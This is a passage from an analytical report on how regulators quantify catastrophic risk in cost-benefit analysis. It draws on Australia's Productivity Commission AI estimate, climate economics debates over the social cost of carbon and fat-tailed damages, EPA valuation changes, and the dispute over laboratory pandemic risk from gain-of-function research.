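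The experiments differ from AI policy analysis in two other ways. They gave equivalent information in both formats, whereas a paragraph on catastrophe usually contains less information than a growth forecast, so some of the extra weight on the forecast may be deserved. The main experiments also didn't involve deaths. Chang and colleagues suggest that the bias could shrink or reverse where people find it distasteful to put a number on something, as in moral choices, and mass death may well be such a case. The experiments make it plausible that a lone growth figure gets extra weight in decisions, but they don't show how much extra weight it gets in a ministry.

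### Australia's A$116 billion

One Australian case includes a prominent number, clear advice and a government decision within four months. In September 2024 the government proposed ten mandatory "guardrails" for AI in high-risk settings, covering areas such as testing, risk planning and transparency. Three months later the Treasurer, Jim Chalmers, asked the Productivity Commission, the government's independent advisory body on economic and social policy, to identify reforms to raise productivity. The terms of reference called for quantitative analysis of the reforms' "measurable benefits" where possible, but not for an estimate of harm.

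The final version of the Productivity Commission's *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025) explains how the Commission estimated that AI would add A$116 billion to GDP "over the next decade". Studies had estimated that AI would raise multifactor productivity, the part of output growth that extra labour and capital do not explain, by between 0.5 and 13 per cent over a decade. The Commission judged that gains above 2.3 per cent were likely. It converted the 2.3 per cent into a rise of about 4.3 per cent in labour productivity, and then into the GDP figure.

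The Commission called this a "back of the envelope estimate" and stressed the uncertainty. The lowest estimate, 0.5 per cent, gives A$26 billion, and the highest, scaled the same way, would give roughly A$650 billion. The A$116 billion appears to be the extra output per year once the gains have arrived, though the wording makes it easy to misread as a ten-year total. It is 4.3 per cent of A$2.7 trillion, which is about one year of Australian GDP.

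The Commission described the harms only in words. It took its categories, which include biological and chemical attacks and loss of control over AI systems, from the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence by a large group of experts. It argued that few of these risks are wholly new and that regulators should focus on how much AI adds to them. Its modelling appendix has headings for AI's effect on productivity, for better use of data and for the cost of complying with privacy law, but none for harm.

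The A$116 billion is an estimate of everything AI might add to the economy, and the Commission did not estimate how much of it the guardrails would delay or prevent. If, hypothetically, they had cost 1% of the gain, the loss would have been about A$1.2 billion a year. The Commission opposed the guardrails on grounds that do not depend on the size of the gain. It thought that the government had not checked whether existing laws already covered the same harms, that the proposal could class common tools such as ChatGPT as high-risk, and that rules about procedure do not directly prevent harm.

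The Commission cited figures for what regulation can cost, drawn from studies of the EU's privacy law. The studies found that technology venture investment in Europe fell by 24 per cent relative to the United States, and that the number of new apps entering the market halved. The Commission acknowledged that most of this evidence was short-term, and it gave no matching figure for the value of the privacy protected.

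The Commission advised making AI-specific law only as a last resort, for particular uses of AI that existing law cannot be adapted to cover. That approach suits harms with an established regulator, such as faulty medical devices, better than it suits catastrophic risk. A general-purpose model that helped someone make a biological weapon would not fall within any one regulator's field. The Commission expected the new AI Safety Institute to work with the regulators, which may close part of this gap.

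#### How the figure travelled

The Commission first published the estimate in its interim report of August 2025. Its news release said that, although the full effects were still uncertain, AI "will likely add more than $116 billion". *AI laws should be a last resort*, an article in the Australian Computer Society's magazine, Information Age, reported that the Commission wanted to pause work on the guardrails "given its potential economic benefits", and gave the A$116 billion figure in the next paragraph. Readers could easily conclude that the whole sum depended on the decision about guardrails.

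#### What the government decided

When the interim report appeared, the government was preparing to regulate AI and considering a dedicated AI Act, according to Information Age. The law firm Allens, in *Harnessing AI and data through a new regulatory blueprint* (2025), summed up the Commission's advice as a "stop sign for economy-wide AI reform". On 2 December 2025 the Australian Government published its *National AI Plan* (2025), which dropped the mandatory guardrails. Goldenfein, Parker and Weatherall (2025), in *Australia's national AI plan has just been released*, called this "a major reversal". The government kept existing law as the foundation and set up an AI Safety Institute with A$30 million to help manage specific risks.

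The government's approach closely matches the Commission's advice. The Commission welcomed the plan in its final report, which came out eight days later, so only the interim report was available in time to influence the plan.

Whether the Commission's A$116 billion figure changed any minister's mind can only be inferred. The plan gives a different reason for the decision, quoted in *Australia unveils AI policy roadmap* from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. It says Australia already has "robust existing legal and regulatory frameworks". Other factors also favored the decision. Business groups generally wanted to delay mandatory rules, countries with about half of the OECD's combined GDP had passed no AI-specific law, and the Australian Government's release on the plan pointed to private investments that could exceed A$100 billion. The government might well have made the same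 choice without the Commission's figure. At most, the record supports the claim that people arguing for a pause could state the economic stakes in one number, and that the Commission had given the other side no comparable figure.

### Evidence that the total seldom decides

If cost-benefit analysis rarely settles a decision, a gap in the analysis can do only limited damage. The economists Robert Hahn and Paul Tetlock surveyed the American evidence in 2008 and concluded that economic analysis had little impact on regulation. Jerry Ellig and colleagues added in 2012 that it rarely, if ever, determines an agency's decision, and more often affects smaller aspects of a rule. Caroline Cecot and Hahn (2020) found that agencies sometimes write the analysis after they have settled the rule, in which case an effect missing from the analysis could not have caused the choice. Some American climate rules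 had large net benefits under one president and net costs under the next, which also suggests that the policy sometimes determines the numbers.

Susan Dudley, a former head of OIRA, reported in 2022 that the office's records show agencies withdrawing about 6 per cent of the rules they send for review and OIRA returning fewer than 1 per cent. These percentages leave out rules that agencies softened or abandoned because they expected trouble in review, so they probably understate its influence. They are also little help in judging the effect of a figure like Australia's, which appeared while the government was still deciding whether to legislate.

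American courts have not required a number either. They ask whether an agency gave adequate reasons for its choices. In *Investment Company Institute v. CFTC* (2013), investment groups challenged a rule that made certain funds register with the derivatives regulator and report data, complaining that the regulator had not quantified the benefit of preventing future financial crises. The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the rule and wrote that "the law does not require agencies to measure the immeasurable". The case is a close parallel to AI because a financial crisis is also a rare and costly event whose probability is hard to estimate.

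An agency cannot count on such a ruling. Two years earlier the same court struck down a rule on shareholder voting, partly because the Securities and Exchange Commission had neither adequately quantified certain costs nor explained why it could not. In 2024 the Supreme Court ended judicial deference to agencies' readings of unclear laws, and some lawyers expect this to make courts stricter about agencies' analysis too.

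Jonathan Masur and Eric Posner, law professors at the University of Chicago, think that agencies already have too much freedom to leave benefits unquantified. *Unquantified Benefits and the Problem of Regulation Under Uncertainty* (2016) examines major American rules whose analyses give no figure for important benefits, and argues that agencies should estimate such benefits even when the evidence is poor. Their concern, the reverse of the Australian one, is that an official who can cite a benefit of unstated size can justify almost any cost, and nobody can later check whether the official was right.

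### When a description weighs too much

Words can also make a risk look larger than it is. Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who ran OIRA under Obama, uses the term "probability neglect" for people's tendency to focus on how bad an emotionally charged outcome would be and pay little attention to how likely it is. Livermore thinks that governments neglect catastrophic risks on the whole, but accepts that some psychological biases have the opposite effect. People overestimate risks that they dread or can easily picture, and films have made several catastrophes easy to picture.

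When an analysis describes human extinction without giving a probability, a frightened reader may react the same way whether the risk is 1 in 100 or 1 in 100 million. That could lead to a costly rule that removes almost no risk, or one that delays medical advances that would have saved more lives than the rule does. If the risk is very small, a rough estimate would support a less strict rule, so people who doubt the danger from AI also have a reason to ask for an estimate.

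Quantification fixation would lead readers to give an unquantified catastrophe too little weight, while probability neglect would lead them to give it too much. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether the reader feels dread. A reader can test a document by asking whether its recommendation would change if the risk were a thousand times smaller. If the text gives no way to tell, the recommendation is not tied to the size of the risk.

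## How climate economics priced catastrophic outcomes

Since the early 1990s, climate economists have faced a problem much like the one AI analysts face now. They could estimate the cost of cutting emissions fairly well, but had little idea how to value a small chance that warming would ruin the world economy. Their early models assigned extreme warming a low cost. Critics then showed that this risk, if treated more fully, could outweigh everything else in the analysis, and economists still disagree about how to respond. US agencies adopted a price for carbon, changed it several times and abandoned it in 2025.

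### The price of one tonne

The social cost of carbon is the monetary value of the damage from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. Analysts can multiply it by the tonnes a rule would prevent and count the result as a benefit. American agencies began estimating it after a federal appeals court ruled in 2008 against a fuel economy standard whose analysis had given carbon cuts no monetary value. Global ELR, a legal publication, reports that an interagency working group issued the first government-wide figure in 2010 and that agencies have used such figures in more than 150 regulatory actions.

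The economist Maureen Cropper, who reviewed a later estimate for the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), described the calculation as four steps (EPA 2023). Analysts project population, income and emissions, work out how the emissions change the climate, estimate the damage, and discount it to its present value. An integrated assessment model is a computer model that combines these steps. The working group ran three of these models and settled on $21 a tonne, later raised to $33, according to the MIT economist Pindyck's *Climate Change Policy* (2013).

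The weakest step is the damage estimate. William Nordhaus, the Yale economist who built one of the first of these models, assumed that warming reduces world output by a fraction that grows roughly with the square of the temperature rise. Modellers usually set the formula so that 2°C or 3°C of warming reduced output by a few per cent, then used it for much higher temperatures. The table compares a simplified version of his formula with an alternative that the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman preferred, both set to a 3 per cent loss at 3°C.

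| Warming | Loss of output, standard formula | Loss of output, Weitzman's formula |
|---|---|---|
| 3°C | 3% | 3% |
| 5°C | 8% | 8% |
| 10°C | 26% | 29% |
| 20°C | 58% | 74% |

If incomes grow by 1.5 per cent a year for two centuries, people will be almost 20 times as rich as today. A 26 per cent loss would still leave them about 15 times as rich. Yet Weitzman expected warming of 10°C to 20°C to cause mass extinctions and the breakdown of ecosystems. The modellers had included extreme warming in the total but counted it as a modest loss to very rich people, which is harder for a reader to notice than an omission.

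No evidence supported that price. Weitzman thought economists used the squared formula because they knew it from other work. Pindyck traced one common justification, a loss of 1 to 5 per cent of output at 4°C of warming, to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which had taken the estimate from a survey of the same kind of model.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that the problem was more fundamental than a poor formula. His "dismal theorem" combines a claim about probability with a claim about human welfare.

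The claim about probability starts from uncertainty about how widely outcomes vary. If outcomes follow a bell curve and an analyst knows its spread exactly, a result five standard deviations below the average has a chance of about 1 in 3.5 million. If the analyst has to estimate the spread from ten observations, the chance rises to about 1 in 3,700, because the true spread may be wider than the sample suggests. Such a distribution has a fat tail, meaning that the probability of extreme outcomes shrinks slowly as they get worse. More data makes the tail thinner, but no finite record contains enough rare disasters to determine how thin it is.

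The uncertain quantity in climate science is climate sensitivity, the warming that eventually follows a doubling of carbon dioxide. The IPCC's best estimate in 2007 was 3°C. Weitzman averaged the upper ends of 22 studies and got a 5 per cent chance of more than 7°C. After adding a rough allowance for gases released by thawing soils, he assumed a 5 per cent chance of more than 10°C and a 1 per cent chance of more than 20°C. He called these figures "unbelievably crude" and said his argument did not depend on them.

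Economists assume that losing a dollar hurts more the poorer a person is. They measure welfare as "utility", commonly defined as minus 1 divided by consumption, with today's consumption counted as 1. Halving consumption lowers utility from -1 to -2, cutting it to a hundredth lowers utility to -100, and utility falls without limit as consumption approaches zero.

The next table adds up the expected loss from four disasters under two invented tails, taking harm as 1 divided by consumption.

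| Consumption falls to | Harm | Probability, thinner tail | Probability × harm | Probability, fatter tail | Probability × harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.01 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.01 |
| 1/100 | 100 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.001 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 |
| 1/1,000 | 1,000 | 1 in 10 million | 0.0001 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.01 |
| 1/10,000 | 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion | 0.00001 | 1 in 1 million | 0.01 |

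With the thinner tail, the sum settles at about 0.0111 however many rows the analyst adds. With the fatter tail, every row adds another 0.01, so the sum grows without limit and there is no finite expected loss. Weitzman's own case is more extreme because he put the fat tail on the logarithm of consumption. Each further tenfold fall in consumption then lowers the probability by a smaller factor than the one before, so later rows add more than earlier ones. Strictly, his proof concerns how much people today would give up for one sure extra unit of future consumption, and that amount also has no limit.

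Weitzman did not take the infinity literally. He removed it by setting a floor on consumption, below which people die, and tying that floor to a quantity like the value of a statistical life, but for civilisation as a whole. The answer then depends on the floor. If this civilisation-level value is 1,000 times a person's consumption, society would give up 83 per cent of its consumption to remove a 0.5 per cent chance of a catastrophe that ends all life. At 100 times, roughly the usual figure for one human life, the same formula gives 33 per cent. No data can show which multiple is right for a civilisation.

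Weitzman wanted modellers who ignore the tail to justify doing so, and he objected to setting small, imprecise probabilities "precisely to 0". He did not conclude that governments should spend almost everything on climate policy. In a later article, Weitzman (2011) wrote that he cared far more about the basic ideas than about the particular mathematics.

### Nordhaus on the conditions

Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, replied that the theorem holds only under very strong assumptions, including that utility falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. He gave the example of an asteroid that the world could deflect for $10 trillion. If zero consumption is infinitely bad, the world should pay even if the chance of impact is 1 in 10 billion or far smaller. Societies accept tiny risks of ruin when removing them would cost too much, so he thought it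 more realistic to treat ruin as extremely bad but not infinitely bad.

The tail also has to be fat enough. Both tails in the table above are fat by the usual statistical definition, but only one makes the sum infinite. Nordhaus worked out that the sum is infinite only if people's aversion to risk is strong relative to how fast the tail thins.

He then looked for evidence on that speed in the economic history of 188 countries from 1950 to 2007. Falls of more than half in output per person were not rare, occurring in 1.1 per cent of country-years, but the probability dropped quickly as the falls got larger. His estimates imply that a tenfold deeper collapse is at least 200 times less likely, whereas the harm in the table grows only tenfold per row. On this evidence, the sum converges.

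This evidence is limited because it comes from national disasters. A country in collapse can trade with others, receive aid and send refugees abroad, but none of that help would be available if the whole world economy collapsed. The data also cannot include a disaster that left nobody to record it, and the most extreme cases it does include all come from Liberia.

Nordhaus had better evidence on temperature. He criticised Weitzman for averaging the upper limits of separate studies, since combining independent studies should narrow the uncertainty. He also used 400,000 years of ice-core data to cap climate sensitivity at around 12°C. Carbon dioxide and temperature each raise the other, so their correlation in the ice overstates how strongly carbon dioxide drives temperature. The 12°C figure can therefore serve as an upper limit, though Nordhaus admitted it was "uncomfortably high". Weitzman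 had already argued that a ceiling on temperature would not be enough, because nobody knows how much damage 10°C would do.

Nordhaus also pointed out that the theorem does not include policy, whereas a cost-benefit analysis counts only the change a policy makes. If no policy could stop the worst asteroids, those asteroids should not affect the choice between asteroid policies.

He concluded that no one had yet found a case where unlikely, extreme outcomes outweigh everything else, but that analysts should keep looking. His other candidates included earthquakes, financial meltdowns, asteroids and "robotic enslavement". Despite the tone of the exchange, both men thought that rare disasters could drive climate policy. They disagreed about whether ordinary cost-benefit analysis could still handle them.

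### Pindyck's charge of false precision

Pindyck called the models behind the official price of carbon "close to useless" for policy, because a modeller can get almost any result by choosing the inputs. Nordhaus's assumptions implied a social cost of carbon of about $20 or less, and those of the British economist Nicholas Stern implied more than $200. According to Pindyck, each would have got roughly the other's answer with the other's inputs. Much of the gap came from the discount rate, which was about 5.5 per cent for Nordhaus and far lower for Stern.

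Pindyck was harsher about the damage formulas, which he wrote that modellers had made up, whereas scientists can at least argue about climate sensitivity from evidence. He called using the formulas at 5°C or 7°C "a completely meaningless exercise". The models therefore provide no information about catastrophic outcomes, which he considered the main influence on the true cost of carbon. A figure such as $21 hid this gap because it looked like a measurement.

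Pindyck based his alternative on Cold War analysis of nuclear war. Nobody had data on the chance of a war between the United States and the Soviet Union, so analysts worked with events that might plausibly happen, and their estimates still helped governments judge arms control treaties. For climate, Pindyck proposed agreeing on a range of catastrophic outcomes, expressed as percentage losses of productive capital, and on rough probabilities for each. Estimates would count as plausible if a range of economists and climate scientists accepted them, so the method amounts to a simple form of expert elicitation. Analysts would then calculate the value of avoiding those outcomes under several discount rates and degrees of risk aversion. A value that stayed large in every case would support strict emission cuts.

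Other economists suggested keeping the models and attaching probability distributions to the unknown inputs. Pindyck (2015) argued in *The Use and Misuse of Models for Climate Policy* that this would gain nothing, because nobody knows the distributions either. The same objection applies in part to his own proposal, since experts who cannot estimate a distribution may not be able to estimate a plausible probability. But his method lets readers see the guesses, whereas an integrated assessment model includes its guess about catastrophe in a formula that few ministers will read.

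Pindyck did not think ignorance justified doing nothing. He compared emission cuts to insurance and noted that some economists, including himself, favoured starting with a carbon tax at roughly the official figure and adjusting it up or down as evidence emerged.

### What US agencies published, and what they withdrew

The working group tried to represent catastrophe by including a figure for unexpectedly severe warming. Three of the four figures it published in 2010 ($5, $21 and $35 a tonne) were averages across the model runs at different discount rates. The fourth, $65, was the 95th percentile at the middle rate, so only one run in twenty gave a higher cost. By 2021, the central average was $51 and the 95th percentile was $152.

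The 95th-percentile figure improved on a single average, and it let an agency check whether a rule looked better if climate damages turned out to be high. But the model runs used the damage formulas that Pindyck criticised, so the figure reflected only the severe outcomes those models could produce and excluded catastrophes they didn't cover. It also marked where the worst 5 per cent of runs began, without showing how bad they got.

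Successive governments then changed the price substantially. The first Trump administration used estimates of $1 to $7 a tonne, with discount rates of 3 to 7 per cent, according to Global ELR (2024). The Biden administration restored the earlier method, which gave $51. In 2023 the EPA issued its own estimate of $190 for a tonne emitted in 2020. Mondaq, a legal news site, attributed most of the increase to a lower discount rate and better science. Cost of Carbon's *EPA Values for the social cost of greenhouse gases* puts the EPA's figure at $120 with a discount rate of 2.5 per cent, $190 at 2 per cent and $340 at 1.5 per cent, so lowering the rate by one percentage point almost triples the price.

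Even the highest of these figures is incomplete. In a presentation for Vermont's climate council, EPA (2024) acknowledged that the update still left out many categories of climate impact.

On 20 January 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Unleashing American Energy*, that disbanded the working group and withdrew its estimates. On 12 February 2026 the EPA went further. It rescinded the 2009 "endangerment finding", the legal basis for limits on greenhouse gases from vehicles, and announced savings of more than $1.3 trillion (Jones 2026, *EPA Emissions Repeal*). In September it repealed much of a rule on carbon from power plants and claimed savings of about $310 billion.

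Economists outside the government estimated a net loss from part of the package, where the EPA had estimated a net gain. *Losing the Endangerment Finding*, published in August 2026 by the Washington research institute Resources for the Future, puts the net cost to Americans of repealing the car standards at more than $700 billion over about 25 years. A companion article from the institute in November estimates that extra air pollution from the car and power plant repeals adds about $780 billion to the loss. These totals cover different sets of vehicles and plants from the EPA's, so they should not be subtracted from one another. Each side in this dispute can at least inspect the other's numbers, but a government that withdraws its price for a tonne of emissions no longer has to defend one.

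### Air pollution goes from dollars back to words

The EPA then did something similar with air pollution, a harm that scientists understand far better than climate catastrophe. Fine particles (PM2.5) and ozone shorten lives, and for decades the EPA had put a money value on the deaths its rules prevented. In January 2026 the *New York Times* reported that the agency would stop quantifying the benefits of reducing these pollutants, according to The Regulatory Review's *Valuing the Benefits of Reducing Fine Particles* (2026).

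The actual decision, set out in the analysis for a rule on new gas-burning turbines, is narrower. The EPA wrote that it would stop monetising the benefits but keep counting emissions until it had enough confidence in its modelling. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) describes this as a pause while the agency considers other techniques. An EPA spokesperson told the news site Axios that not monetising an effect "DOES NOT equal not considering" it (*The fallout from EPA's pollution shift*, 2026).

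With this change, EPA (2026) reports firms' compliance costs in dollars and emissions in tonnes, but describes the pollutants' health effects only in words, in a separate chapter. Mixing formats in this way distorted choices in the experiments by Chang and colleagues.

The EPA's reason was that its earlier figures gave the public "a false sense of precision". In *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, Resources for the Future quotes and rejects each of the agency's reasons. The EPA had published ranges and sensitivity tests for years, and in the 2000s it had asked experts how strongly particles affect death rates. Several independent panels had reviewed its methods. The agency estimated that a 2024 standard on fine particles would prevent up to 4,500 premature deaths and yield up to $46 billion in net benefits in 2032.

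Some of the EPA's doubts are reasonable. In its 2024 rule, the agency acknowledged that the effects of particles are more uncertain at very low concentrations, where much of the remaining benefit would come from as the air gets cleaner. That uncertainty could justify a wider range or a separate figure for the doubtful part, but not removing the whole benefit while keeping the costs. Resources for the Future, whose economists work in the field that produced these estimates, found only six lines on cost uncertainty in the turbine analysis, ending with the remark that costs "may be overestimates".

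The EPA judged that the turbine rule would affect the economy by less than $100 million a year, so leaving out the benefits probably did little to change it. The same reasoning would matter much more if the agency applied it to a national air quality standard. In Trump's first term, the EPA had already left the benefits of reducing particles out of its proposal to revise the limits on mercury from power plants, and the next administration put such benefits back into its analyses.

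Pindyck and the EPA both complained of false precision, but Pindyck wanted rough numbers with the guesswork stated openly, while the EPA replaced its numbers with a description. Air pollution also shows that better evidence does not guarantee that a harm will be counted in the total, since the EPA stopped counting it after a change in leadership despite decades of studies and reviews. An estimate of AI risk would rest on much less evidence.

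### What carries over to other poorly understood risks

The most useful technique for an AI analyst comes from Nordhaus. He imagined planners deciding how far from a fault line to allow buildings. They first consider only earthquakes with at least a 1 per cent chance each year, then lower the cut-off to 0.1 per cent, 0.01 per cent and so on, recalculating the safe distance each time. They can stop if the distance settles at, say, 120 metres, but if it keeps growing, the answer depends on the cut-off they choose. An analyst comparing AI rules can do the same with assumed disasters of 10,000, a million and a billion deaths, each rarer than the last, and report whether the preferred option changes. This doesn't require a model of how the disasters would happen.

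AI policy analysts should test a second formula whenever they extend one beyond the evidence, as Weitzman did for climate damage. When they cap a loss, they should also show the result under a different cap, because changing the cap alone produced Weitzman's range of 33 to 83 per cent. Reporting a high-end figure beside the average helps only if the underlying range includes the catastrophe. Weitzman also asked how to compare the tail risks of warming with those of its remedies, such as nuclear power and geoengineering. An AI analysis should likewise include any disaster that a restriction might make more likely, for instance by delaying a defence against a pandemic.

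A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm whether it comes from a lorry or a power station, so every agency could use the same price. AI policy has no comparable unit to price. Two models trained with the same amount of computing may pose very different dangers, depending on what they can do and who has access to them.

Nordhaus could cap climate sensitivity because he had ice cores, 18 climate models and a century of thermometer readings. Climate economists had good evidence for how emissions affect temperature, but guessed at how much damage extreme temperatures would do. AI analysts have to guess at the equivalent of both steps, because no comparable record or physical law links an AI system's abilities to the chance of disaster or limits how much harm it could do.

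Weitzman included "runaway computer systems" among a handful of catastrophes that his theorem might cover. He ranked all of them below climate change, partly on "raw intuition". For asteroids, he argued that astronomers know their orbits and how often they have struck. For genetically modified crops, he argued that natural selection had already acted on countless mutations without producing a disaster. He offered no such reason for computer systems. By his own test of how much past data and prior knowledge limit the worst case, AI belongs nearer to climate change than to asteroids. The risk could still be very small, but this lack of knowledge removes the usual grounds for setting the figure to zero.

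## How biosecurity weighed pandemic risk against research benefits

Biologists produced numerical estimates of the risk that a laboratory accident could start a pandemic, although they had only a handful of recorded infections to work from, while climate economists had a century of thermometer readings. The disputed experiments, called gain-of-function research, can make a pathogen more dangerous, for instance by helping it spread. Supporters argue that the work helps scientists recognise dangerous strains in nature and prepare for them. Critics fear that an escaped strain could kill millions.

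In October 2014 the US government paused funding for gain-of-function research on the influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. It asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts, how to judge future proposals, and the board was still deliberating fifteen months later (NSABB 2016). The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, hired the consultancy Gryphon Scientific to assess the risks and benefits. Gryphon calculated the risk of accidents but described most of the benefits in words. AI policy documents usually do the reverse. Before Gryphon began, scientists on opposing sides of the debate had published estimates of the accident risk that differed by a factor of about 40 million.

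### Two estimates of the same accident

A laboratory accident becomes a pandemic only if a worker catches the virus, the infection spreads to other people, and the outbreak goes global. An analyst can calculate the probability of a pandemic by multiplying the probabilities of these steps, as long as each probability assumes that the earlier steps have already happened. For example, a 1 in 100 chance that a worker is infected and a 1 in 10 chance that an infected worker starts an outbreak give a 1 in 1,000 chance of an outbreak.

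Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, supported the pause and gave an illustrative calculation of the risk. American laboratories registered to handle dangerous agents had reported four infections at the second-highest containment level in 2,044 laboratory-years, or about 0.2 per cent a year for each laboratory. Outbreak models put the chance that such an infection would spread widely at between 5 and 60 per cent. Multiplying the two gives each laboratory a yearly chance of causing a widespread outbreak of between 1 in 10,000 and about 1 in 800.

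To estimate the death toll, Lipsitch and Inglesby assumed that a pandemic would infect 24 to 38 per cent of seven billion people, as past influenza pandemics had, and kill between 1 and 60 per cent of those infected. The 60 per cent comes from recorded human cases of H5N1 bird flu. They published a range of 2 million to 1.4 billion deaths, though their own factors give about 17 million to 1.6 billion. With the corrected toll, the expected deaths from one laboratory-year of this work are between about 1,700 and 1.9 million, compared with their published range of 2,000 to 1.4 million, so the error hardly affects the conclusion.

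A month later Ron Fouchier, a virologist at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam who had run some of the best-known experiments, published a reply, *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015). (Influenza researchers use ferrets as stand-ins for people.) The reply used the same chain but adjusted it for the precautions in his own laboratory, to which ten people had access. Fouchier calculated infections per worker, which the table converts to a laboratory of ten.

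| Step, per laboratory-year | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier |
|---|---|---|
| Starting chance that a worker catches the virus | 1 in 500 | 1 in 7,000 |
| Stricter containment and training | No change | Divide by 10 |
| Vaccinated workers | No change | Divide by 3 |
| Antiviral drugs after an exposure | No change | Divide by 5 |
| Resulting chance of an infection | 1 in 500 | 1 in 1 million |
| Starting chance that an infection spreads | 5% to 60% | 5% to 60% |
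| Vaccinated, treated workers shed less virus | No change | Divide by 100 |
| Quarantine | No change | Divide by 100 |
| Virus adapted to ferrets, not people | No change | Divide by 2 |
| Chance of an infection that spreads | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 800 | 1 in 400 billion to 1 in 33 billion |

Fouchier called this risk negligible, since 33 billion years is several times the age of the Earth. He also thought the assumed death toll was unrealistic, because doctors miss mild cases of bird flu and so overstate how often it kills. But the dispute over the probability matters far more. With the same toll of 17 million deaths and the usual $10 million per death avoided, the low end of Lipsitch and Inglesby's probability range implies an expected loss of about $17 billion per laboratory-year, compared with about $400 for the low end of Fouchier's.

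### Where the factor of 40 million comes from

Fouchier's lower chance of an infection accounts for a factor of about 2,000, and his lower chance of spread accounts for a factor of 20,000. The largest single items are the two 100-fold reductions near the bottom of the table, which together account for a factor of 10,000. Fouchier assumed that a vaccinated and treated worker would shed about a hundredth as much virus, and that quarantine would reduce the worker's contacts from about 100 people to one or none.

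Both reductions depend heavily on somebody noticing the exposure, because a worker who doesn't know about it takes no drug and goes home as usual. Without the allowance for drugs, Fouchier's calculation gives one infection in 200,000 laboratory-years. If staff miss one exposure in ten, an infection after a missed exposure would occur once in 2 million laboratory-years. His highest figure for spread, 60 per cent, falls to 30 per cent after the halving for a virus adapted to ferrets. Multiplying the two gives one escape in about 7 million laboratory-years instead of one in 33 billion.

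That change raises Fouchier's estimate about 5,000-fold. Vaccination would still reduce shedding after a missed exposure, but Lipsitch and Inglesby's best guess is that it would do so by a factor of less than two. The resulting risk, one escape in 7 million years, is still small and about 8,000 times below their estimate, so the change does not prove them right. But it shows how much the result depends on the share of exposures that staff miss, which neither side had measured.

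The missed exposures also show why each probability has to be conditional on the earlier steps. Suppose 100 exposures would each cause an infection without treatment, and staff miss ten of them. They treat the other 90 with a drug that prevents 80 per cent of infections, so 18 of the treated workers still fall ill. Of the 28 workers who fall ill, ten had an exposure that nobody noticed. Staff miss only 10 per cent of exposures, but quarantine would fail for 36 per cent of infections.

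Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, called the factor of 10 arbitrary and the factors of 100 unsupported. They thought that drugs and vaccination together would cut the spread by a factor of 5 to 8, and only if somebody noticed the infection in time. They also accused Fouchier of counting some protections twice, because many of the laboratories behind the 0.2 per cent figure already vaccinated and treated their staff. They pointed to three recent incidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in which staff had moved dangerous material out of containment, believing it was safe. Such a mistake defeats all of the original laboratory's safeguards at once, so multiplying their separate effects would understate the risk.

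Lipsitch and Inglesby also disputed Fouchier's starting rate. None of the recorded American infections involved a virus, so he took the rate for viruses to be less than one infection in the 2,044 laboratory-years observed. But a record with no events is weak evidence that the rate is very low. A standard statistical rule estimates the highest plausible rate by dividing 3 by the number of years, which here gives 0.15 per cent, close to the 0.2 per cent they had used. By the same reasoning, ten years without an AI catastrophe would rule out only yearly chances above roughly one in four.

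Both sides' ranges for the chance of an escape span a factor of 12, because they vary only the chance of spread, from 5 to 60 per cent. Fouchier gave no range for his factors of 10 and 100, although he wrote that the first was an assumption and that exact figures for individual safety measures did not exist. His range therefore left out the uncertainty in his weakest evidence. A reader who saw only one of the two papers would not have known that a qualified opponent's estimate differed by a factor of millions. A sensitivity analysis that covered every factor, including the guesses, would have shown which one affects the estimate most.

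#### One assumption on both sides of the ledger

Fouchier argued that a virus adapted to ferrets would probably spread less well among people. Lipsitch and Inglesby replied that this undercut the case for the experiments, which was that results in ferrets help health agencies spot dangerous strains in nature. If only a quarter of the strains that researchers make transmissible in ferrets were dangerous to people, the risk estimate would fall by three quarters, but three out of four warnings based on the experiments would be false.

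Fouchier argued in his defence that animal studies can teach basic biology even when scientists have to check the results before applying them to people. That is reasonable, but it changes the claimed benefit from early warning of a pandemic to general knowledge, which is harder to value. The audit of AI documents records what capability each one assumes, to help identify the same kind of mismatch.

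### Two figures for one laboratory in Kansas

US officials had faced a similar problem a few years earlier with the National Bio and Agro-Defense Facility (NBAF), a federal laboratory for animal diseases in Manhattan, Kansas. Congress required the Department of Homeland Security to assess the risk of a pathogen escaping and the National Research Council, an independent scientific body, to review the assessment. The main worry was foot-and-mouth disease, which rarely harms people but can shut down a country's meat exports.

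The department's 2010 estimates implied a nearly 70 per cent chance that a release would cause an infection outside the laboratory within 50 years, at a cost of $9 billion to $50 billion. The 2012 update lowered the chance to 0.11 per cent. The estimated yearly chance fell roughly a thousandfold, from about 2.4 per cent to about 0.002 per cent.

Some of that fall may reflect a safer building, since by 2012 the department had a much more detailed design to assess, with additional safeguards. But the National Research Council's reviewers did not accept the new figure. They found that the department had assumed very low rates of human error without evidence, underestimated how much infectious material could escape, and mishandled the links between failures.

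The effect of links between failures is easy to underestimate. If each of two safety barriers fails once in 1,000 uses and the failures are unrelated, both fail together once in a million uses. If one failure in ten has a cause that disables both barriers, such as a power cut, both fail about once in 10,000 uses, a hundred times as often. Several mistakes of this size would be enough to lower the estimated risk a thousandfold without any change in the actual risk.

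The government built the laboratory despite the outside review, but the review gave Congress and the public a reason to distrust the 0.11 per cent figure, which most readers could not have checked. The reviewers could say what was wrong with it because the department had published its chain of assumptions along with the total.

### Risks in numbers, benefits in words

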